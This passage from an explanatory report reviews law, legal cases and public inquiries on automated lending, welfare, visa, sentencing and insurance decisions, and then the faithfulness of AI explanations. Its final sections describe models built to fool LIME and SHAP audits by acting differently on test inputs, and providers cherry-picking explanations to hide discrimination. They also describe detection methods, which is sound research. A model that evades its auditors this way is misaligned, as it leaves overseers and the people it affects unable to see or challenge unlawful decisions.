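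The GDPR right is certain to apply only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so a lender whose officers judge each file themselves may owe applicants less information about its system than one whose officers sign whatever the system recommends. For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, largely removes this problem. Whenever automated processing of personal data plays any part in assessing creditworthiness, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. These rights apply even if an officer makes the decision and the score was not decisive.

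American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

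The official commentary on Regulation B describes a way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Here are some invented figures:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of past debts | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 |
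| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The lender would report past debts and a short credit history as the main reasons. The applicant would then know roughly where to look for the mistake but not which entry is wrong, because "past debts" could refer to several.

The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors the system scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a grey area between failing and passing, the reasons must come from both. A lender therefore has to know which stage produced the refusal, and an officer's signature is not enough to show that.

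### Who owes what under the AI Act

The GDPR mostly covers how personal data is handled. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Five of its articles are most relevant to the refused loan.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who receives it | Start date for credit scoring |
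|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Deployer and authorities can use the records | 2 December 2027 |
| 14: oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Deployer's staff | 2 December 2027 |
| 26: use | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and disclose its use | Mainly the applicant, the provider and authorities | 2 December 2027 |
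| 73: serious incidents | Provider | Report the incident | National authority | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| 86: explanation | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicant | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 14 comes close to addressing the problem of the officer who signs without looking. As activeMind.legal quotes it, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. But an officer who is aware of the bias may still give in to it, and the provider does not control how many files the lender gives its officers each day.

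The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's own duty as a deployer, which is to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An officer with two minutes per file could argue that the support is inadequate, but would have to rely on the article's general wording. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It lists better evidence, including a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

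An amendment that took effect in July 2026 weakened Article 4, which since February 2025 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy. The new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The lender must still do something about training, but an officer misreading the score would not prove that the lender had broken the rule.

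The logs required by Article 12 are meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a credit system's log might record the score and the time but not whether the officer opened the receipts. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks must keep them with the records they hold under financial services law.

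A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it or, where applicable, of the deployer becoming aware of it. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A model that regularly marked down applicants of one ethnic origin would probably qualify, but one wrongful refusal based on a settled debt probably would not.

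The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. The right applies if the lender based the decision on the system's output and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, sees it as secondary to the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive limits its role further for consumer loans. It could matter more for a job applicant whom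 a recruiter rejects after reading an AI ranking.

### Which of these duties apply now

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

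The postponement covers Articles 12, 14 and 26, so the lender does not yet have to comply with them in December 2026. The amendment did not change the starting date of Articles 73 and 86, which are in a different chapter, so on paper they have applied since 2 August 2026.

The refused applicant probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The right exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies credit scoring as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The amended Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Articles 73 and 86 therefore probably have little practical effect on lending until December 2027, though the wording can be read differently.

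The exemption may also last well beyond 2027. Under the recitals, the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell an unchanged credit system to new lenders in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but systems for private lenders have none. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether retraining a model on recent loans counts as a significant change in its design, since lenders commonly update their models this way.

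### Who pays when a system causes harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs software to change in use therefore cannot assume that it will escape liability because the software changed. This is a legal answer to Matthias's worry about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict.

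The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data, so these rules could help a patient injured because diagnostic software missed a tumour. They would not help the refused borrower, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss and, according to its recitals, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

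The borrower would have to use another route, such as the GDPR's right to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, set by AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

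AB 316 is narrow. It creates no new duty of care, so the claimant still needs a legal basis for suing and must prove the case. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of other people. The lender could not defend itself by saying that the model caused the harm, but it could argue that the credit bureau supplied a false record and that no reasonable lender would have noticed. The law rules out one way of claiming a responsibility gap, but courts must still deal with the problem of many hands, where several people or organisations contributed to the harm.

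### Can the provider answer for a customer's decision?

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, tests whether the company that built a screening tool can be liable for discrimination alongside the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. SCHUFA made much the same argument about its scores.

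In July 2024, the judge in Mobley v. Workday allowed the main discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. American discrimination laws can apply to an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it, and Mobley alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others. The judge distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's criteria. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it found jobs for people.

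In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and say its recommendations kept them from progressing. Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways, but the judge decided that the applicants shared the central question of whether the recommendation system put older people at a disadvantage. In July 2025, she extended the action to features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

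These rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not find that Workday's tools discriminated. The agency theory comes from employment law and would not automatically apply to a credit provider. Still, it shows how a court could consider the role of parties other than the person who made the final choice. The theory gives rejected applicants a way to seek evidence from the company that has it, whereas New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers and employment agencies to obtain a bias audit.

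### The duty to explain and the evidence needed to do it

The refused borrower would naturally start with the lender, and under most of these laws the lender is the one to ask. The Consumer Credit Directive, Regulation B in the United States and, once it takes effect, Article 86 all require the lender to explain the decision. But the provider knows how it trained and tested the model, and the bureau knows where the entry about the debt came from. The provider may also control the logs if it runs the system on its own servers.

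SCHUFA reduces this mismatch by placing duties on the agency that calculated the score, if the score was decisive. American law does almost the opposite. When a lender refuses credit because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The report could reveal the settled debt, but not how much weight the lender's model gave it.

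Regulators are better placed than applicants to obtain information. As the CJEU notes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, data protection authorities can demand the information they need from both the organisation that controls the processing and any company that processes data on its behalf. Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, gives the applicant no right to demand anything from the provider. If the lender never obtained the reasons behind a score, ordering it to explain the score may produce little more than a description of its own procedure.

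The lender can prevent some of this by signing a purchase contract that requires the provider to supply reasons with every score, error rates for different groups of applicants and access to the logs. A large bank can probably insist on these terms, but a small lender may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

The contract should also say how long the evidence must be kept. American lenders must keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Where only that minimum applies, a company could delete the log of a January refusal in July. If the applicant discovered the false debt in September and asked for an explanation, nobody could reconstruct it.

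## What inquiries into failed decisions found

Parliaments, royal commissions and courts can make officials testify and hand over internal documents. Their records can therefore reveal who warned whom, and when, which a refused applicant could not find out alone. But they investigate failures, usually ones large enough to have become scandals, and not lenders whose officers catch the model's mistakes. The cases below therefore show how accountability and learning broke down, but not how common such breakdowns are.

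### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must later account for what they spent. From 2013, the tax administration, which paid the benefit, gave each application a risk score using a model trained on past applications. An employee then checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the employee, who still made the decision, received no information about why a score was high and so had to guess what to look for.

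Much of the damage came after the check. For years, if a parent received 10,000 euros in benefit and owed the childcare provider another 2,000, but could prove payment of only 1,500, the administration reclaimed the full 10,000. The model selected some of these families, while fraud teams found others by investigating childcare agencies and stopping their customers' benefits. A more accurate model would not have changed the fraud teams' methods or the repayment rule.

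The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch national. It also found that the administration had kept records it no longer needed of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and had used nationality to search for organised fraud. The authority judged these practices unlawful, and the use of nationality to assess risk discriminatory. In 2021 it imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros, which one part of the state paid to another.

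In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee criticised the tax administration, ministers, parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

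In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the administration's legal advisers, had already warned in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. Palmen had identified both the wrong and the remedy, so it is a poor excuse to say that her warning looks clear only in hindsight. Inquiries can, however, make such warnings look more obvious than they were, because investigators know which ones proved right.

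The highest administrative court changed its reading of the law in 2019, so that parents who could prove part of their costs no longer lost the whole benefit. The administration stopped using nationality in the model and later abandoned the model. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least 30,000 euros. Even so, a second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

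### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which reclaimed supposedly overpaid welfare benefits, was rule-based automation rather than AI, because it did not learn from data or predict anything. It applied the same calculation to everyone, which gave wrong results for people with irregular incomes.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme used annual figures from the tax office and divided them by 26. For example, someone might have earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Their annual income of 26,000 dollars averaged 1,000 a fortnight. They had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation made it look as if they had concealed 1,000 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights.

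Staff had previously investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Under the automated scheme, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference, often years later. If the recipient could not produce old payslips, the department could use the average to calculate a debt.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. An appeal might have led to a public precedent, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging. The government conceded that the method was unlawful only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

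According to the Federal Court, the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and collected 751 million of it. Under a settlement the court approved in 2021, the government refunded recipients, dropped the remaining debts and paid 112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejects that finding. The commission also criticised senior officials and, in a sealed chapter, referred several people to other bodies.

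Consequences for individuals came slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could not punish those who had left, so only four serving employees received penalties such as fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. After its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, it reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the government conceded in court.

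The government stopped relying on averaging alone, and in December 2020 it changed income reporting so that recipients report pay when they receive it. Employers' payroll data helps to fill in the form. This deals with the mismatch the scheme had tried to exploit, and is close to double-loop learning.

### Visa applications and prison sentences

*Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (Gualdi and Cordella, 2021) compared the UK visa service and the Wisconsin courts, using government documents, parliamentary inquiries and press reports. In both cases, a person remained in charge of every decision, as the loan officer does.

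From 2015, the visa service used a tool that rated applications green, amber or red for their supposed risk, based on criteria that included nationality and age. Officials then granted 96% of green applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. Their daily targets were 75 decisions on green applications, 35 on amber and 25 on red. An official who handled only one colour in a seven-hour day would have had less than six minutes for each green application and about 17 for each red one. The government's inspector of borders and immigration called the targets "challenging" and warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

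The grant rates do not show that the colours swayed officials, because a tool that correctly identified risky applications would produce a similar pattern. Officials also granted almost half of the red applications, so they were not simply following the rating. Gualdi and Cordella report that managers were not expected to review a decision that matched the colour, which is more revealing than the grant rates. If an official wrongly refused a red application, no reviewer would notice. The service would find mistakes mainly among overrides, and could easily conclude that overriding caused them.

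The Home Office told critics that the tool only sorted applications and that officials made the decisions, but it refused to disclose the weights. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, took legal action. According to JCWI's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool from 7 August 2020 and to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality when it redesigned the process. No court had yet ruled on whether the tool was discriminatory.

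The Wisconsin case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a shooting. He pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and a judge who had seen his high risk scores sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that he could not examine the tool, that it based his scores on the records of similar people and that it used his gender.

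Gualdi and Cordella reproduce the general form of the tool's scale for violent reoffending. The score is lower for people who are older or were older at first arrest, and higher for those with a history of violence or of breaking conditions. Loomis could check that his age and record had been entered correctly, but not how much weight each item carried.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports containing scores must carry written warnings, including that the maker keeps the weighting secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier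 than it should. Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

Gualdi and Cordella state that decision-makers in both cases had to justify disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it. That fits the visa service, but *Loomis* requires judges to give independent reasons whether they agree with the tool or not. This rule may still have little effect in practice, because a judge can find reasons after reading the score. A warning that the score may be unreliable is also hard to apply without a figure for how unreliable it is.

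In a later chapter, *Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* (2024), the same two researchers call the result "entangled accountability", meaning that the machine and the human share responsibility for the decision. They are right that officials worked from inputs they could not examine, and that looking at the official or the software alone would miss this. But a forum cannot question a machine or impose consequences on it, so someone still has to decide which people must answer for the tool, the daily targets and the review policy. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose two well-known controversies and did not interview the people who made the decisions.

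### The nH Predict litigation

Many older Americans receive Medicare, their public health insurance, through private insurers under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, the insurer decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need to stay, among other things. In November 2023, patients and relatives sued UnitedHealth over the tool's use. No court has yet decided whether their central allegations are true.

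The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool replaced doctors' judgement. They also allege that the insurer set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the 1% figure comes from a report by the health news outlet STAT, based on internal documents. UnitedHealth Group denies both the targets and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

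For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target would probably make sense only as an average over many patients. An average would leave room for exceptions, but an employee who let one patient stay four days longer would have to cut four days from other patients' stays. If the target existed, overriding the tool to extend a stay made it harder for the employee to meet that target, whatever the written policy allowed.

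The insurer describes a different process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to a physician, who decides from the patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use the tool to plan for discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies, though the insurer says they set these review dates using their own clinical judgement.

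The review dates matter even if this account is entirely accurate. If the tool predicts 14 days for a patient who needs 20, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14, the prediction has influenced when the physician considers ending coverage, even if the physician never sees it. For a patient with a longer prediction, the physician might not consider ending coverage until a week later.

The plaintiffs' claim that the tool has a 90% error rate is weak. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal or by an administrative judge, but they also say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure that comes from research on a different type of insurance. If both figures were right, 20 out of 10,000 patients denied coverage would appeal and about 18 would win. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and the patients who appeal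 may well have the strongest cases.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a better indication that something changed. It found that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, as cited in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). Axios (2024) reported that the insurer refused a larger share of prior authorisations (requests for approval before care begins) each year as it automated its process. However, naviHealth began managing the insurer's post-acute care in July 2019 and brought its own staff and procedures as well as the tool, so the increase does not show which of these was responsible.

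The plaintiffs say that Gene Lokken, who had broken his leg and ankle, lost coverage after about 19 days, and that several other patients lost it after 8 to 14 days. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that, according to the lawsuit, plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 out of pocket to continue their care.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the insurer's written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court could rule for either side without deciding whether nH Predict was accurate. A federal judge in Kentucky allowed part of a similar case against another insurer, Humana, to proceed on comparable grounds, according to Mealey's (2025).

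In March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered the insurer to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, staff incentives and the company's internal AI Review Board. Her *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) did not require the insurer to produce the source code or data, and did not settle whether the tool made coverage decisions. Records of employees' pay and appraisals are probably more useful than the code for finding out whether they were free to disagree with the tool's predictions.

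The plaintiffs want compensation based partly on the premiums they paid (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the insurer to amend its answer to add the defence that courts should not reopen prices filed with a regulator. The court also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates. Under the earlier timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027.

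The insurer says coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests they did before. It also renamed naviHealth in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Neither shows whether the insurer changed how staff treat the predictions during a patient's stay.

### Who answered, and what changed

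| Case | What the system did | What staff could do | Who had to answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits | Scored applications for risk | Decide, without knowing the reasons for the score | Mainly ministers and the tax administration | Repayment rule changed, model withdrawn |
| Robodebt | Calculated debts from average income | Little before the notice went out | Ministers and senior officials | Averaging alone ended, income reporting changed |
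| UK visas | Rated applications by colour | Grant or refuse, under daily targets | Home Office | Tool suspended for a redesign |
| *Loomis* | Scored the risk of reoffending | Depart from the score | Sentencing court, on appeal | Limits on use and written warnings |
| nH Predict | Predicted length of stay | Disputed | Insurer, in court | Use in prior authorisation ended, by the insurer's account |

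In the Dutch and Australian inquiries, blame did not fall mainly on front-line staff, contrary to what Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would suggest. This was probably because investigators could obtain documents that led them to managers and ministers. But those responsible were not always punished. Rutte returned to office, and Australia's former department heads could not be given the penalties imposed on their former subordinates. Outside suppliers were barely held to account. The maker of COMPAS was not a party to Loomis's case, while naviHealth, which is a defendant, is owned by the insurer being sued alongside it.

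In several cases, someone corrected or challenged individual decisions long before the organisation changed its routine. Carney ruled against averaging more than two years before the government gave it up. If the plaintiffs are right about appeals, nH Predict's users may have lost case after case without changing how they worked. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describes a similar weakness in clinical AI, where organisations do not always make clear who must monitor and correct a system. Staff who fear blame may keep quiet, which is one argument for blame-free reporting. But Taylor and Palmen both spoke up, and their superiors still did not act.

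## Whether explanations are true to the system

Inquiries can demand memos and testimony, but a refused applicant usually has only the lender's explanation. That explanation supports accountability only if it accurately describes what produced the score. Suppose the settled debt raised the applicant's score from 8% to 12%, but the lender's letter gives a short credit history as the reason for refusal. The applicant cannot dispute the length of the history, so they give up.

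*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can leave out what influenced the output. Plausibility is easy to check by asking readers, but faithfulness is harder because nobody can observe a complex model's reasons and compare them with the explanation. Researchers therefore test it indirectly. They may change a fact that the explanation names and see whether the output changes, plant a cue and see whether the explanation mentions it, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the system's other decisions. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results vary between tasks and models, so measuring faithfulness is still an open problem.

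### What an explanation can look like

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes three common kinds of explanation, which on average add little to the accuracy of people who already see the AI's output. For the applicant who scored 12%, they might read as follows:

- A feature attribution divides the score among facts about the applicant: "The debt added four percentage points to your risk."
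- A counterfactual names a change that would have led to a different result: "Without the debt, we would have approved the loan."
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases: "Here are five earlier applicants with files like yours. The model rated them all above 10%."

The lender could also use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a scorecard that adds a fixed number of points for each fact, so that the calculation itself is the explanation.

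Examples are the vaguest of these explanations. If all five earlier applicants had unpaid debts, this applicant might guess that debt was the problem, but the five probably had other things in common too.

### Dividing up a risk score

SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 idea for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For a loan application, SHAP divides the rise in risk above some baseline among the facts about the applicant.

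Imagine another lender, which accepts riskier borrowers and refuses only those with a default risk above 0.30. Its model uses two facts.

| Employment gap? | High debt? | Default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | Refuse |

An applicant with both has a risk 0.25 above the baseline of 0.10. How much of that comes from the gap depends on the order in which one adds the facts. Adding the gap to a clean file raises the risk by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding it to a file that already shows high debt raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.15 to 0.35. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

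- employment gap: ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15
- high debt: ½ × (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.10

The shares add up to the full rise of 0.25. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness. Part of the result is a convention, even though completeness makes it look like a full account of the decision. The gap alone adds 0.10 and the debt alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.10 appears only when an applicant has both, and the method splits it equally between them.

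The shares can also mislead applicants. An applicant who learns that the debt contributed 0.10 may expect that paying it off would lower the risk to 0.25, when it would fall to 0.20. If the cut-off were 0.22, this applicant would wrongly conclude that paying off the debt was pointless.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If the provider compares the applicant with someone who has high debt but no gap, the explanation attributes the whole difference of 0.20 to the gap and none to the debt, because both people have high debt. Yet paying off the debt would still turn the refusal into an approval.

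Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A linear method treats each feature on its own when the model simply adds up separate effects. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the feature matters at all near the case in question. This is a worst-case result, so some attributions may still be accurate, but an applicant has no guarantee of that without further assumptions about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Here, the lender could delete the debt from the file and run the score again.

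### Two true answers to the same question

In the example, removing the employment gap lowers the risk to 0.15 and removing the high debt lowers it to 0.20. Either change reverses the decision, so the lender can truthfully choose to send either "we would have approved you without the employment gap" or "we would have approved you without the high debt".

The applicant can pay off a debt but cannot undo a gap in employment, so the letter about the debt is more useful. If the debt is a mistake in the bureau's records, only that letter would help the applicant discover it. But if the gap was parental leave, a lender worried about a discrimination complaint might mention the debt only to avoid one. Each letter faithfully gives part of the reason for the decision, so checking whether each statement is true would not reveal why the lender chose one letter over the other.

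*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender that says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. The lender tells a woman that she would have received the loan if she had earned 10,000 euros more and worked two more years. She would also have received it if she had been male and nothing else had changed. That explanation involves only one change, so the lender has broken its own rule to hide it.

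An auditor may not notice when a provider cherry-picks explanations. In one of the paper's tests, a provider claimed to choose explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code but found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. It took a check of 100 cases to find eight explanations that broke the stated rule. A provider could also look at the available explanations first and then announce a rule that favours the one it likes. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

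The lender's incentives are part of the problem. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast a developer debugging a model, who wants the real reason for an error, with a bank whose refused customer may use the explanation against it. They conclude that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable where interests conflict. That conclusion seems too strong for simple errors. A lender gains nothing by refusing a good borrower over a debt that no longer exists, so both sides want to find the mistake. The argument is much more convincing when a faithful explanation would expose unlawful discrimination.

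### When explanation methods disagree

Attribution methods often contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often met such disagreements. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

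The researchers then applied six explanation methods to the same predictions. Their data included 1,000 German loan applicants, described by twenty facts each. The methods often differed on which facts mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Their results differed more for the loan applicants than for criminal defendants described by only seven facts, possibly because a longer list can be ranked in more ways. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

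*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, instead trace many of the disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see, such as the baseline and what it means for a fact to be "absent". On this view, asking which method is correct often makes little sense because the methods answer different questions, as with the two baselines in the example above. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. A lender that followed it would have to say whom it was comparing the applicant with, although the checklist cannot determine whether that comparison is fair.

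Some parts of an attribution are also more stable than others. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of replacing an exact number, such as a person's age, with a band. In up to 94% of cases, this greatly changed the amounts that SHAP assigned to features without changing the predicted class, but the ranking of features stayed almost the same. A lender using one model and one method therefore has better support for saying that debt was the main factor than for saying that it added four points.

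### Explanations that hide discrimination

A provider can build a model to deceive explanation methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with two popular attribution methods. Both methods test a model on artificial variations of a case, and a model can behave differently on those than on real people. One of the paper's models classified German loan applicants by gender alone, yet its explanations looked innocuous.

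A more recent paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), proposes a detection method that uses only real cases. The method takes the fact that an explanation names as most important and finds other applicants who are similar on that fact. It then tests whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about the applicant in question. If gender alone drives the decisions, other women's results will predict a woman's result very well, and the results of people with similar loan payments will predict it less well.

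Rawal and colleagues recreated the deception in ten settings, two of them using the German loan data. Their check ranked the correct explanation above the false ones every time, whereas two older measures failed in half of the comparisons. However, the researchers already knew the correct explanation and included it among the candidates. An auditor who did not suspect gender might never test for it, and an auditor without data on applicants' gender could not do so. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that deception remains possible while auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model.

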